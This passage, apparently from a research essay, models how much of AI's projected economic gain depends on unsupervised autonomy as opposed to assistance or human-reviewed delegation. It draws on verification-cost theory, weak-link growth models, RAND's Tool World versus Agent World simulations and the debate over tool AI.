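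The size of the difference therefore depends on the number of agents and the amount of work available to them. The next table continues the example with the AI that solves 85% of problems.

| Work available | Agents | Output with co-pilots only | Output with autonomous AI | Autonomy-dependent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piece per person | More than the work needs | 0.87 | 0.96 | 34% |
| Unlimited | One per person | 0.87 | 1.56 | 80% |
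| Unlimited | Ten per person | 0.87 | 9.21 | 98% |

The match with the earlier 34% is a coincidence. Ide and Talamàs assume that there is more work than people and agents together can do, which rules out the first row. They also assume that computing power is abundant compared with human time. If both assumptions hold, the share approaches 100% as the number of agents grows, regardless of the other values.

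The model favours autonomy by assuming that a failed attempt does no harm beyond the lost output and that an agent can always detect when it is stuck. No errors go unnoticed, so checking finished work would be pointless. The model also compares autonomy with assistance rather than supervised delegation, which makes the share larger. If people could delegate whole tasks and check each result in 27% of the time the work would take them, as in GDPval, each person could check 3.7 results in the time one task takes unaided. With 85% of those results right, output would be 3.15. The share would then fall from 98% to 71% with ten agents per person, but would still be 97% with a hundred.

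### When there is more computing power than work

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, asks what happens when agents outnumber the available pieces of work. If the agents are autonomous, computing power becomes free and people who know less than the AI (85% of the population in the example above) lose their jobs. Most of the income goes to whoever owns the scarce work, perhaps a firm with loyal customers.

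If every task still needs a person, whether for judgment, accountability or a physical act, human time becomes the bottleneck. Everyone has a job and all income goes to labour. Pay also becomes more equal, but not completely equal, because deep knowledge adds less when everyone has a capable, free assistant. Garicano's example is radiology, where liability and real-world variation keep a person involved in every case, and pay is at a record high.

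A legal requirement for human input could therefore affect the distribution of income much more than it affects output. In the first row of the table, it would lower output by about 10%, from 0.96 to 0.87, but people would receive all of that output as pay.

The amount of work isn't fixed, however. In Garicano's model, entrepreneurs can create new work by paying a "packaging cost", which covers specifying the job, supplying the data, verifying the result and making it safe to pay for. If this cost is lower than the value of what the AI can produce, firms keep creating work until computing power is scarce again, which keeps people's time valuable. For example, at a packaging cost of 0.60, an AI worth 0.85 per attempt leaves 0.25 to pay for computing. If mandatory checks, which protect pay when the amount of work is fixed, added another 0.30, the cost would rise to 0.90, above the AI's 0.85,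 and nobody would create the work.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues, whose theory sets the falling cost of automating a task against the cost of verifying it, put errors at the centre. They write the second cost as

**cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time ÷ experience**

Feedback time is how long it takes for real outcomes to show whether a result was right. It can be milliseconds for an error in code and years for an investment in a start-up. People with experience can foresee some outcomes without waiting for them.

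A firm automates a task if an agent costs less than a person. It can afford to check the agent's work if verification costs less than the firm is willing to spend. These two conditions divide work into four kinds, and the table gives illustrative examples.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial zone", such as matching invoices | "Runaway risk zone", such as a ten-year company strategy |
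| **Expensive to automate** | "Human artisan zone", such as repairing an old boiler | "Pure tacit zone", such as building trust between rival governments |

The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues expect it to widen because computing power grows much faster than human experience. Experience may even shrink, because junior staff learn by doing the routine work that agents now take over, and senior staff produce training data for their replacements every time they correct an agent.

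MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes the time people need for checking as "fixed by biology". This claim is stronger than the theory, in which better monitoring tools shorten feedback time and simulated practice builds experience.

### Growth that isn't growth

Since others bear part of the losses, firms may use agents in the runaway risk zone anyway. Catalini and colleagues write the amount of harmful work as

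**X = (1 − τ) × (1 − v) × L**

where *L* is the amount of work agents do, *v* is the share that people can afford to verify, and *τ* is how closely agents do what people intended. As an illustration, 100 units of agent work with *v* at 30% and *τ* at 90% include 7 harmful units. If agents then do ten times as much work and *v* falls to 10%, the verified work rises from 30 units to 100, while the harmful work rises from 7 to 90.

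Harmful work uses real resources and can pass every test or meet every target until its flaws show up. Catalini and colleagues call this "counterfeit utility" and warn of a "hollow economy", where measured activity grows much faster than anything people value. Suppose agents prepare 1,000 tax returns, which households buy for $100 each. Two years later, 300 turn out to be wrong and cost $300 each to fix. GDP includes $100,000 for the returns and $90,000 for the repairs, but households have paid $190,000 for 1,000 correct returns worth $100,000.

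The paper's examples of hidden losses include the 2010 stock market "flash crash" and Zillow Offers, which relied on pricing software and overpaid for houses until it closed in 2021. These examples show that automated systems can build up hidden risks, but they don't show how common this is or how large the losses from AI agents would be.

The theory also assumes that unverified work adds nothing to output. In the first illustration, 70 of the 100 units go unverified, and the theory gives them no value even though agents did 63 of them as intended. On this assumption, unsupervised operation can't add value, just as checking can't add value in Ide and Talamàs's model. Neither model can therefore show how much autonomy is worth, because that depends on how often unchecked work is good enough, which both assume rather than measure. At the software company He and colleagues studied, engineers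 did not undo more changes after review became lighter, so most of the unchecked work was probably worth something.

### When machines do the checking

The main objection to Catalini and colleagues is that verification is being automated too. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that documents will come with a checklist of properties that AI models have confirmed, such as accurate facts and consistent logic. Cunningham expects machine checking to spread from proofs and code to other knowledge work as models get better at judging correctness.

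In *AI just gave you superpowers*, an interview published by the investment firm a16z crypto, Catalini partly agrees, saying that AI will often check AI's work before a person sees it. Eddy Lazzarin, the firm's technology chief, adds that the cost of verification is also falling, though more slowly than the cost of automation, and he doubts that verification will always be hard for machines.

Catalini and colleagues respond that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work. Firms would then believe they had verified more of the work while its quality declined. Catalini and colleagues model this with a penalty, which they assume is much greater than one but don't estimate. The penalty should also vary by task, since they call verification "easy" where people can confirm an answer without knowing how the machine found it, as with a mathematical proof.

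Their other reply rests on how they define verification. Once a machine can do a check, such as running a test, they count it as ordinary execution. Verification is then whatever machines can't yet measure, so automation can never replace it, though it could become very small. Catalini seems to expect it to shrink considerably. In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, he says that AI keeps expanding what can be measured, and predicts that machines will match human intuition about unfamiliar situations in less than a decade.

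A widening gap between the cost of running a model and the cost of reviewing its work doesn't necessarily make autonomy more valuable. The illustration below uses GDPval's costs of $361 for a task and $86 for a review, and assumes a perfect model that costs $5 per run. The run cost halves every year for five years, while the review cost falls by either 10% or 40% a year.

| | Today | Five years later, checks 10% cheaper each year | Five years later, checks 40% cheaper each year |
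|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a check | $86 | $51 | $6.70 |
| Cost of a run | $5 | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| Check ÷ run | 17 | 325 | 43 |
| Autonomy-dependent share, fixed demand | 24% | 14% | 2% |
| Autonomy-dependent share, elasticity of 1 | 68% | 75% | 49% |

Checks become more expensive relative to runs in both cases. But if demand is fixed, the share falls even when checking improves slowly. If demand grows as the price falls, the share rises when checking improves slowly and falls when it improves quickly. Estimates of how quickly checking costs are falling would therefore be more useful than evidence that they are falling more slowly than automation costs.

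### The limit set by work only people can do

If some part of production, such as review, must stay human, it could hold back the rest. Economists call such a part a *weak link*. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986 because a seal failed. It also quotes the economist Charles Jones as saying that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

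Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI. As The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* explains, they found that automating most tasks has very different effects on growth from automating all of them. The following illustration uses their approach with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, as in Korinek and colleagues' model:

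**output = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) ÷ X + s ÷ H)**

Here *s* is the weight of the human-only part, *X* is the amount of machine work and *H* is the human hours in the human-only part. Output, *X* and *H* all start at 1. If *H* stays at 1 while *X* grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero and output approaches 1 ÷ *s*. Output can therefore never exceed 3.7 times its starting level when *s* is 27%, or 20 times when *s* is 5%.

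| Machine work | Output, *s* = 27% | Autonomy-dependent share | Output, *s* = 5% | Autonomy-dependent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 | 43% | 1.9 | 10% |
| 10 times | 2.9 | 79% | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 times | 3.6 | 97% | 16.8 | 84% |
| Unlimited | 3.7 | 100% | 20 | 100% |

The shares depend on the assumptions that the human-only part is supervision and that output would grow as fast as machine work if no supervision were needed. A small human part reduces output only slightly at first, but by much more once machine work is abundant. At this elasticity, the share equals the human part's share of income if people are paid what their work adds. If supervision were the bottleneck, a growing share of income would go to supervisors, as in Garicano's case where every piece of work needs a person.

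If other weak links also limit output, less of the gain from AI depends on removing supervision. Suppose supervision makes up 5% of production and another 10% must stay human anyway, perhaps because customers want a person. With unlimited machine work, output reaches 6.7 times its starting level with supervision and 10 times without it. Removing supervision then accounts for 37% of the total gain, compared with 100% if supervision were the only weak link. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only once the vast majority of weak links are gone.

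The ceiling also depends on how many people do the human-only work. If *s* is 27% and 27% of workers start in that work, *H* rises to 3.7 and the ceiling to about 14 once everyone else joins them. GDPval's limit of 3.7 tasks arises differently, because people in that case have already stopped doing the tasks and spend all their time checking the output.

The elasticity matters most, because the general ceiling is *s*<sup>−σ ÷ (1 − σ)</sup>, where *σ* is the elasticity:

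| Elasticity | Ceiling, *s* = 27% | Ceiling, *s* = 5% | Ceiling, *s* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.8 | about 190 | 160,000 | 100 million |
| 1 or more | none | none | none |

Catalini and colleagues argue that even if AI did 99% of execution, the last 1% of human oversight would hold back explosive growth. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output could still grow a hundredfold, but at 0.2 it could only about triple.

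The lower figure comes from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the best-known recent work on weak links according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that in their simulations, output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible only after 2100. Jones and Tonetti base their model on US history, where automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). But past machines always left some tasks to people, so that history can't show what happens when AI takes over the remaining ones. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer depend on human labour.

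Others think machines can replace people much more easily. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* responds to a model in which remote work substitutes for other work with an elasticity far above one, so output has no ceiling. The reply argues that a high average elasticity today doesn't rule out a bottleneck, because the average can hide one part of production that is hard to replace. Supervision could be such a part if the law requires a person to do it, because even better AI could not replace that person.

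## RAND's estimate of growth with assistive and with autonomous AI

These models show how far output could rise, but not how fast. Sytsma estimates output year by year in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, which RAND published in October 2025. The paper compares two advanced economies that are identical in 2025. In "Tool World", AI only ever helps people. In "Agent World", AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person, and firms can add more of them by buying more computing. Sytsma presents the two worlds as extremes, not forecasts.

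### The equations for the two worlds

Output *Y* depends on capital *K*, human workers *L* and the level of technology *A*:

- **Tool World: Y = K<sup>0.35</sup> × (A × L)<sup>0.65</sup>**
- **Agent World: Y = K<sup>0.35</sup> × (A × (L + ω × N))<sup>0.65</sup>**

Here *N* is the number of agents and *ω* is the number of workers one agent can replace. With these exponents, doubling labour raises output by 57% if capital stays the same, and by 100% once capital has doubled too.

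In both worlds, technology improves only through research:

**new technology per year = λ × R × A<sup>φ</sup>**

*R* is research effort, *φ* is 0.45, and *λ* is set so that technology grows 0.9% in 2025. Because *φ* is below one, the same research effort produces slower percentage growth as technology advances. Sytsma bases this on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which calculated that each doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

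In Tool World, AI raises each human researcher's productivity by 10% to 90% but doesn't directly help anyone else. In Agent World, agents also work as researchers, and each counts as one or more people.

The number of agents equals the stock of computing times *χ*, the number of agents that one unit of computing can support. The price of computing falls 15% a year, so a dollar buys about 26 times as much computing in 2045 as in 2025. After a "takeoff" year, *χ* also rises as the price falls, by up to the same factor. A dollar could therefore buy more than 600 times as many agents in 2045 as in 2025.

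### How much of the input is guesswork

Sytsma simulated both worlds 1,000 times, each time with different random values for nine parameters. RAND grades the evidence for each.

| Parameter | Range | RAND's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Saving rate | 20% to 30% of output | Well established |
| Boost to researchers from AI tools | 10% to 90% | Weakly grounded |
| Spending on computing | 0.3% to 10% of output | Weakly grounded |
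| Workers that one agent replaces (*ω*) | 1 to 10 | Highly speculative |
| Researchers that one agent replaces | 1 to 20 | Highly speculative |
| Agents per unit of computing (*χ*) | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Highly speculative |
| Earliest takeoff year | 2026 to 2030 | Pure speculation |
| How fast *χ* rises as computing gets cheaper | 0.1 to 1 | Pure speculation |
| Change in *φ* as agents take over research | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

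The growth gap between the worlds depends most on *χ*, whose range covers a factor of a thousand. An agent needs 100 petaFLOP-days of computing at the top of the range and 100,000 at the bottom. One petaFLOP-day is the computing done in a day by a machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. Sytsma cites an estimate that a human brain would use 87 petaFLOP-days in a working year, which is close to what an agent needs at the top of the range.

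Sytsma chose the ranges for most of these parameters by judgment, so the averages across the simulations depend on that judgment too. They show what follows from the assumptions but don't measure how likely each outcome is.

### Growth and output in 2045

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
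| Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

On average, the economy of 2045 is 3.55 times larger with agents than with tools. Agents add 4.0 percentage points to mean growth, while tools add 0.2, or 5% as much. Agents add 2.68 to mean output in 2045, while tools add 0.03, or about 1% as much. So 95% of the growth gain and about 99% of the output gain depend on autonomy.

A few simulations with very high growth pull up the mean, so the 3.55 is not typical. At the median growth rates, Agent World's output in 2045 is only about 1.65 times Tool World's. The autonomy-dependent share is still about 96% there, because tools add so little.

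AI tools produce more growth than agents in about 2% of simulations, where agents are inefficient and computing is scarce. This can happen because the research equation for Agent World doesn't include any boost to human researchers from AI tools, even though the report's overview says researchers in that world have those tools.

Sytsma also finds that growth jumps once agents make up at least 90% of researchers, while a share below 25% adds little. Sytsma infers that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefit. But the number of human researchers follows the same path in every simulation, so a higher share of agents means more agents. There is one agent per human researcher at a 50% share and nine at 90%. The jump therefore shows that having many more agents speeds up research, but not that keeping people in charge of them would slow it down.

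### Why the discounted gap looks small

Sytsma also calculates how much more Tool World would have to produce for a planner to consider it as good as Agent World, adding up output through 2045 and discounting future output by 8% a year. Tool World would have to produce 23% more for a planner who cares little about risk and 10% more for one who cares a lot. These increases are worth 2.8 and 1.2 times the economy's 2025 output.

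The boost is only 10% to 23%, despite an economy 3.55 times as large, partly because it is a percentage of all output over the period, most of which would exist without AI. The two economies also take 10 to 15 years to separate in most simulations, and at an 8% discount rate a dollar of output in 2045 counts for only 21 cents. Risk-averse planners also give little weight to the few simulations with enormous growth.

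If output grew steadily at 1.8% for 20 years, its discounted value would be about 12.1 times 2025 output. Raising growth to 2.0% with AI tools would increase this to about 12.3 times, a gain of about 0.18 of a year's output. Agents would add a further 1.2 to 2.8 years' output, so 87% to 94% of AI's total gain would depend on autonomy, only slightly less than without discounting.

For policy, however, the total matters more than the share. If unsupervised agents carried a serious risk of catastrophe, avoiding it could easily be worth 1.2 years of output, a threshold Sytsma calls relatively modest. Including growth after 2045 raises the range to 2.4 to 7.7 years.

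Sytsma also estimates that bringing the takeoff forward by one year is worth about 60% of a year's GDP. This figure is too high because the method moves all later output forward by a year, including growth unrelated to AI. For example, an economy with no AI and 1.8% growth would show a benefit of about 18% of GDP from a "takeoff" in 2028.

### Inconsistencies in the report

| Item | Versions in the report | Consequence |
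|---|---|---|
| Researchers that one agent replaces | 1 to 10 in the text, 1 to 20 in the parameter table and appendix | Doubles the top of one of the three most influential ranges |
| Growth advantage in 2045 when agents are at least 90% of researchers | More than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points | Changes the most dramatic result by a factor of two |
| What the 10% to 23% boost is a share of | Agent World's output in the text, but the dollar values fit Tool World's | A 23% boost is worth 2.8 years of output on one reading and about 3.5 on the other |
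| Yearly depreciation of computing | 10% in the text, 15% in the table and appendix | The higher rate leaves up to a third fewer agents for the same spending |
| Meaning of *φ* | The text says a positive value makes ideas harder to find, but in the equation it makes them easier | Small, because at 0.45 both readings slow growth by similar amounts |

None of these changes the conclusion that Agent World grows much faster. They do make the exact figures less reliable, especially the largest ones.

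Tool World's 3% gain also looks low by the report's own printed equations. For example, if tools make researchers 50% more productive, the middle of the range, output in 2045 would be about 8% above the no-AI level. A 3% gain corresponds to a productivity boost of about 20%. Using 8% instead of 3% would lower the share that depends on autonomy only from 99% to 97%.

### Tools that help only researchers

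A bigger problem is that Tool World leaves out most of what AI tools already do. For example, AI in Tool World can help customer support staff only indirectly, through better technology. Researchers make up only 0.5% of the model's workforce in 2025.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that research and development accounts for only about a fifth of US labour productivity growth since 1988. The US spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of growth models that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automating research, while automating research alone might not.

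The table below illustrates what happens if tools also make every other worker more productive. It leaves Agent World unchanged and assumes that capital grows in proportion to output.

| Direct productivity gain for all workers | Tool World's output in 2045 (no AI = 1) | Autonomy-dependent share |
|---|---|---|
| None (RAND's assumption) | 1.03 | 99% |
| 15% | 1.18 | 93% |
| 50% | 1.55 | 80% |
| 100% | 2.06 | 60% |

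The customer support trial found a productivity gain of about 15%. Even if assistance raised productivity that much in every job, which is a generous assumption, agents would still account for 93% of the total gain. Assistance would have to double everyone's productivity to bring agents' share down to 60%.

### Agents that can replace anyone without mistakes

Agent World makes the opposite simplification by adding agents to human workers in its production function, so agents can replace people in any job, including physical work. If some work must stay human, the weak links described in the previous section would limit output. Sytsma acknowledges that studies of current AI suggest it complements human workers rather than replacing them.

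The model also assumes that people have solved the problems of safety and control. Its agents cause no losses through failure, so checking their work could only slow them down. An economy-wide estimate that included errors would have to subtract the resulting losses from Agent World's gain, and Sytsma describes the model's result as an upper bound.

The research equation also biases RAND's estimates towards agents. Taken literally, it implies that doubling the number of researchers eventually makes technology about 3.5 times as productive as it would have been. According to Epoch AI, the estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply that output rises by about 0.3% for each 1% increase in research spending, so doubling spending would raise output by only 23%. The full effect takes much longer than 20 years in either case, but RAND's equation still overstates the effect of a large increase in research.

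Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expect slower growth than Sytsma does, even if AI advances quickly. They gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid progress by 2030. If it happens, they predict annual US growth of 3.5% by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Twenty years at that rate would make the economy 34% larger than in Tool World. The survey's scenarios describe AI's capabilities, not whether people supervise it, so we can't use the forecast to estimate how much autonomy adds.

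### When AI researchers improve AI

RAND's 5.8% estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that agents become cheaper only as computing does and that they don't discover better ways to build agents. But AI companies already use AI in their research, which could create a feedback loop.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this loop would keep speeding up AI progress with no growth in human labour or computing. The condition is:

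**return to research × research gain per unit of AI capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1**

The first term is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency (how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level) have both roughly tripled each year. The third term is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each one-point gain on the index makes AI research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

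Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current figure at about 9%, which makes the product of the three terms roughly 0.6. At that value, the loop adds to progress but can't keep accelerating it without more people or computing. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the loop has been getting stronger.

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. They assume it grows threefold a year, but one estimate they cite is tenfold. For illustration, using the tenfold figure and leaving the rest unchanged lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which today's 9% already exceeds. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

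The condition depends on how much AI raises research output, whether or not a person checks the work. Supervision matters if researchers' time becomes the bottleneck, because better AI would then add less and less. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour as one possible bottleneck, along with data and computing for experiments.

AI tools may already help researchers more than RAND assumes even in its most optimistic simulations, which multiply a researcher's productivity by 1.9. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in a METR survey put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview gives roughly 4 times. These figures are self-reported and hard to interpret, and they come from AI development and other technical work, not from all the fields that drive economic growth.

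Researchers disagree about how far such a loop would spread. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy where advances in one research field aid research in others and higher output funds more research. In one simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where growth rises without limit.

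Epoch AI considers this unlikely because AI research also needs experiments, which need more chips. If ideas and experiments can replace each other no more easily than labour and capital can in US manufacturing, a boom driven by software alone would end before efficiency rose tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most economically valuable work. Such a loop would affect AI companies long before it affected GDP.

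### The missing case: agents that people supervise

RAND compares AI that assists people with AI that works unsupervised. It leaves out the case in which AI does whole tasks and a person reviews the work. Part of the difference in growth between its two scenarios therefore comes from handing over whole tasks rather than from removing the reviewer.

To illustrate the missing case, suppose every worker in Tool World stops doing tasks and instead supervises agents, with a supervisory span of *S*. Each person then accounts for *S* people's work, which multiplies labour by *S*. Output rises by a factor of *S*<sup>0.65</sup> if capital stays the same, and by a factor of *S* once capital has grown in proportion.

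To match Agent World's 3.55-fold advantage, the span has to be about 7 if capital stays the same, or about 3.6 if capital adjusts fully. Capital would adjust partly over 20 years, so the required span is between those two values.

| Supervisory span | Output, capital fixed (no AI = 1) | Autonomy-dependent share | Output, capital adjusts (no AI = 1) | Autonomy-dependent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
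| 1 (Tool World) | 1.03 | 99% | 1.03 | 99% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 77% | 2.1 | 60% |
| 3.7 | 2.4 | 47% | 3.8 | None |
| 7 | 3.6 | 1% | 7.2 | None |

"None" means that the supervised economy produces at least as much in 2045 as the average Agent World. Under full review, the span can be at most 3.7 according to GDPval's figures, but sampling can raise it well above 7. In the median simulation, agents give a 1.65-fold advantage, and a span of about 1.7 to 2.2 is enough for the supervised economy to make up for it.

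The illustration leaves out supervised agents' effect on research. If researchers also supervised agents with the same span from 2025 onwards, the span needed to match the average Agent World would fall to between about 2.7 and 4.2 under the research equation as printed. The true reduction would be smaller, because that equation overstates the effect of extra research.

The illustration also understates the required spans because it assumes that agents can do all the work people do today, that running them costs nothing, and that people want everything the agents produce. GDPval's limit is based on office tasks, and nobody has shown a comparable span for nursing or construction. RAND makes similar assumptions about what agents can do and about demand, so these assumptions matter less for comparing the two scenarios than for predicting the actual size of either.

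### One rise or continuing growth

Raising the span from 1 to 3.6 matches Agent World's output in 2045 but may not match it afterwards, because it multiplies labour by 3.6 only once. If the span then stays at 3.6, growth falls back to the rate that population and research allow, although the economy remains larger. Shenk calls a one-time gain, like those from past technologies such as electricity, a "level effect", and a lasting increase in the growth rate a "growth effect".

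RAND's agents can produce a growth effect because their number isn't tied to the population. Once they greatly outnumber human workers, output depends almost entirely on capital, computing and technology. Higher output pays for more machines and agents, which raise output again. Doubling both machines and agents doubles output, so growth doesn't slow as it would if only capital increased. Computing also keeps getting cheaper. Its price takes 28 years to reach RAND's floor of 1% of the 2025 level, so the floor never affects the simulations.

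Supervised agents can keep pace only if the span keeps rising. To make up the difference between 5.8% and 2.0% growth indefinitely, the span would have to rise about 3.7% a year once capital has adjusted, doubling every 19 years. That seems achievable if tools for checking work keep improving. But in the simulations where agents gain 25 percentage points a year, the span would have to double about every three years. People could keep up only by checking a rapidly shrinking share of the work themselves.

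## The case that assistive designs are enough, and the case against it

RAND's two worlds leave out agents that people supervise, as does much of the long-running debate over "tool AI". Gwern traces the term to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the car. Later defenders of tool AI define it much more broadly.

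### What the defenders of tools promise

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the MIT researcher Max Tegmark defines tool AI as controllable AI that helps people reach specific goals. He expects it to advance medicine, reduce road deaths through self-driving cars, speed up clean-energy technology, make goods more abundant and tailor education to each student. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, would add little value beyond that for now.

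The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) claims that tools can capture "almost all" of the benefits that AGI's developers cite. The proposal rates AI systems on autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in two of these would need an approved numerical limit on its risk of major harm, and one strong in all three would need a mathematical proof that people can control it. Any system, including a self-driving car, counts as a tool if it meets the standard for its level.

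Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute, takes a similar view. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), he argues against building AGI. In "Engineering the future", the chapter on what to build instead, he writes that tools can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". He proposes that people make the important decisions and that any autonomous system have a guaranteed limit on what it can do. He admits that some cures would take longer to arrive and calls this a real drawback.

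In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI creates value by providing services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. In his view, many specialised systems could together provide every service that one general agent could, including developing new ones. He includes agents with bounded tasks among these systems, and objects only to a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals.

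In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals. One part generates theories to explain data, and the other uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. It would assist researchers, check the actions AI agents propose, and help people build more capable AI safely. Bengio and colleagues promise "many of the benefits" of AI but concede that many human tasks require agency.

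| Source | Benefits available from the safer design | What may still act without a person checking each result |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute | Almost all | Self-driving cars and other systems that meet safety standards |
| Aguirre | Almost everything people want, some of it later | Systems with guaranteed limits |
| Drexler | Every service a general agent could provide | Agents with bounded tasks |
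| Bengio and colleagues | Many, including faster science | Agents whose actions pass an AI check |

None of these sources estimates how much of AI's projected economic value would remain if AI were limited to assistive designs. The 95% in Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, a summary of a talk by Tegmark, is the share of Americans who prefer tools to superintelligence, not a share of economic value.

### How much depends on the word "tool"

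All four proposals allow some unsupervised operation, so even if they are right, human review could be expensive. Gwern argues against a much narrower design, in which AI only supplies information and people approve and carry out every action.

The earlier weighted estimate put 34% of AI's gain at risk if people had to supervise the work. The table compares that rule with a looser one, which lets driverless taxis and short support enquiries run unsupervised, and a stricter one, which allows AI only to give advice. The estimate for the stricter rule assumes that advice keeps five eighths of the gain from supervised delegation, as in the accounting example.

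| What the rule allows | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|
| Bounded systems may act unsupervised | 16% |
| Agents do whole tasks and people supervise them | 34% |
| AI only advises | 59% |

Tegmark could therefore be roughly right about the first rule while Gwern is right about the last.

The 16% may be too low, because a support agent built on a leading general model would probably be strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. The Future of Life Institute's standards would then require a mathematical proof of control, which nobody can yet provide for such a model. If such agents produced half of the gain from the most dependent work and could not meet that requirement, the loss would be 25%.

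### The evidence for the tool designs

Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute both cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold shows that a narrow tool can be enormously valuable, but examples of successful tools can't show that tools capture almost all of the benefits people expect from AGI. Showing that would require listing those benefits and estimating how much of each a tool could deliver.

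The answer also depends on what counts as a benefit. Aguirre writes mostly about health, science and human control, and welcomes the prospect that fewer jobs would disappear entirely. McKinsey's forecast counts the wages for hours that machines take over as a benefit, so that outcome would lower its total.

Tegmark thinks AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for. If, for example, tools deliver 90% of the benefits now and the rest arrive 20 years late, the delay costs about 3% of the total value at a 2% annual discount rate, and about 8% at RAND's rate of 8%. If tools deliver only half of the benefits, the delay costs 16% or 39%. Even these larger losses might be acceptable if waiting helps avoid a catastrophe.

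Drexler argues in more detail that people can oversee a process without slowing it down. They can participate in it, guide it by setting goals and judging results, or monitor it for signs of danger, and only participation necessarily causes delay. AI systems could therefore improve the basic methods of AI at machine speed while people guide and monitor the research from outside. Under the strict definition used here, this research is mostly unsupervised, since each improvement feeds into the next before anyone has checked it.

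Drexler also points out that a fleet of machines can share what it learns. Suppose a driverless car needs an hour of human advice the first time it meets each of 10,000 kinds of unusual situation. One car would need 10,000 hours of advice, but 3,000 cars that share every lesson would need only a little over three hours each. This helps explain how Waymo can run its taxis with so few remote staff. Sharing lessons would help much less with one-off work such as setting a company's strategy.

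The Scientist AI was a research plan when Bengio and colleagues described it, so its value is harder to judge. Its use as a guardrail could matter most for the economy. The earlier rule for deciding when a check is worth its price depends on the probability of a serious error, which firms rarely know. A reliable guardrail would estimate that probability for each action. If a review costs $86 and catches 80% of errors, and a failure costs $10,000, a firm should send an action to a person only if the chance of error exceeds about 1.1%.

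Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If it also cost as much to run as the agent, say $5 per GDPval task, it would use up about 1.4% of the gain from unsupervised operation. A non-agentic AI used as a guardrail could therefore preserve most of the value of autonomy by making agents safe enough to run unsupervised.

### The economic case against tools

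Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that the slowest step limits how much faster a whole process can get. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double its speed. Removing the person speeds up a process by

**1 + person's time ÷ machine's time**

The table shows how much this varies. The times for strategy and the experiment are illustrative.

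| Work | Time without the person | Person's time | Speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a company's yearly strategy | 1 year | 1 week | 1.02 times |
| A month-long experiment | 30 days | 1 day | 1.03 times |
| Trading, in Gwern's example | Half of the total | Half of the total | 2 times |
| GPT-5 on an average GDPval task | 4.5 minutes | 109 minutes | 25 times |

If the model became ten times faster, the last figure would rise to about 243. This is Gwern's point that as AI improves, more is lost by keeping the person. The figures for the strategy and the experiment would hardly change, because most of their time goes on things a faster model can't speed up.

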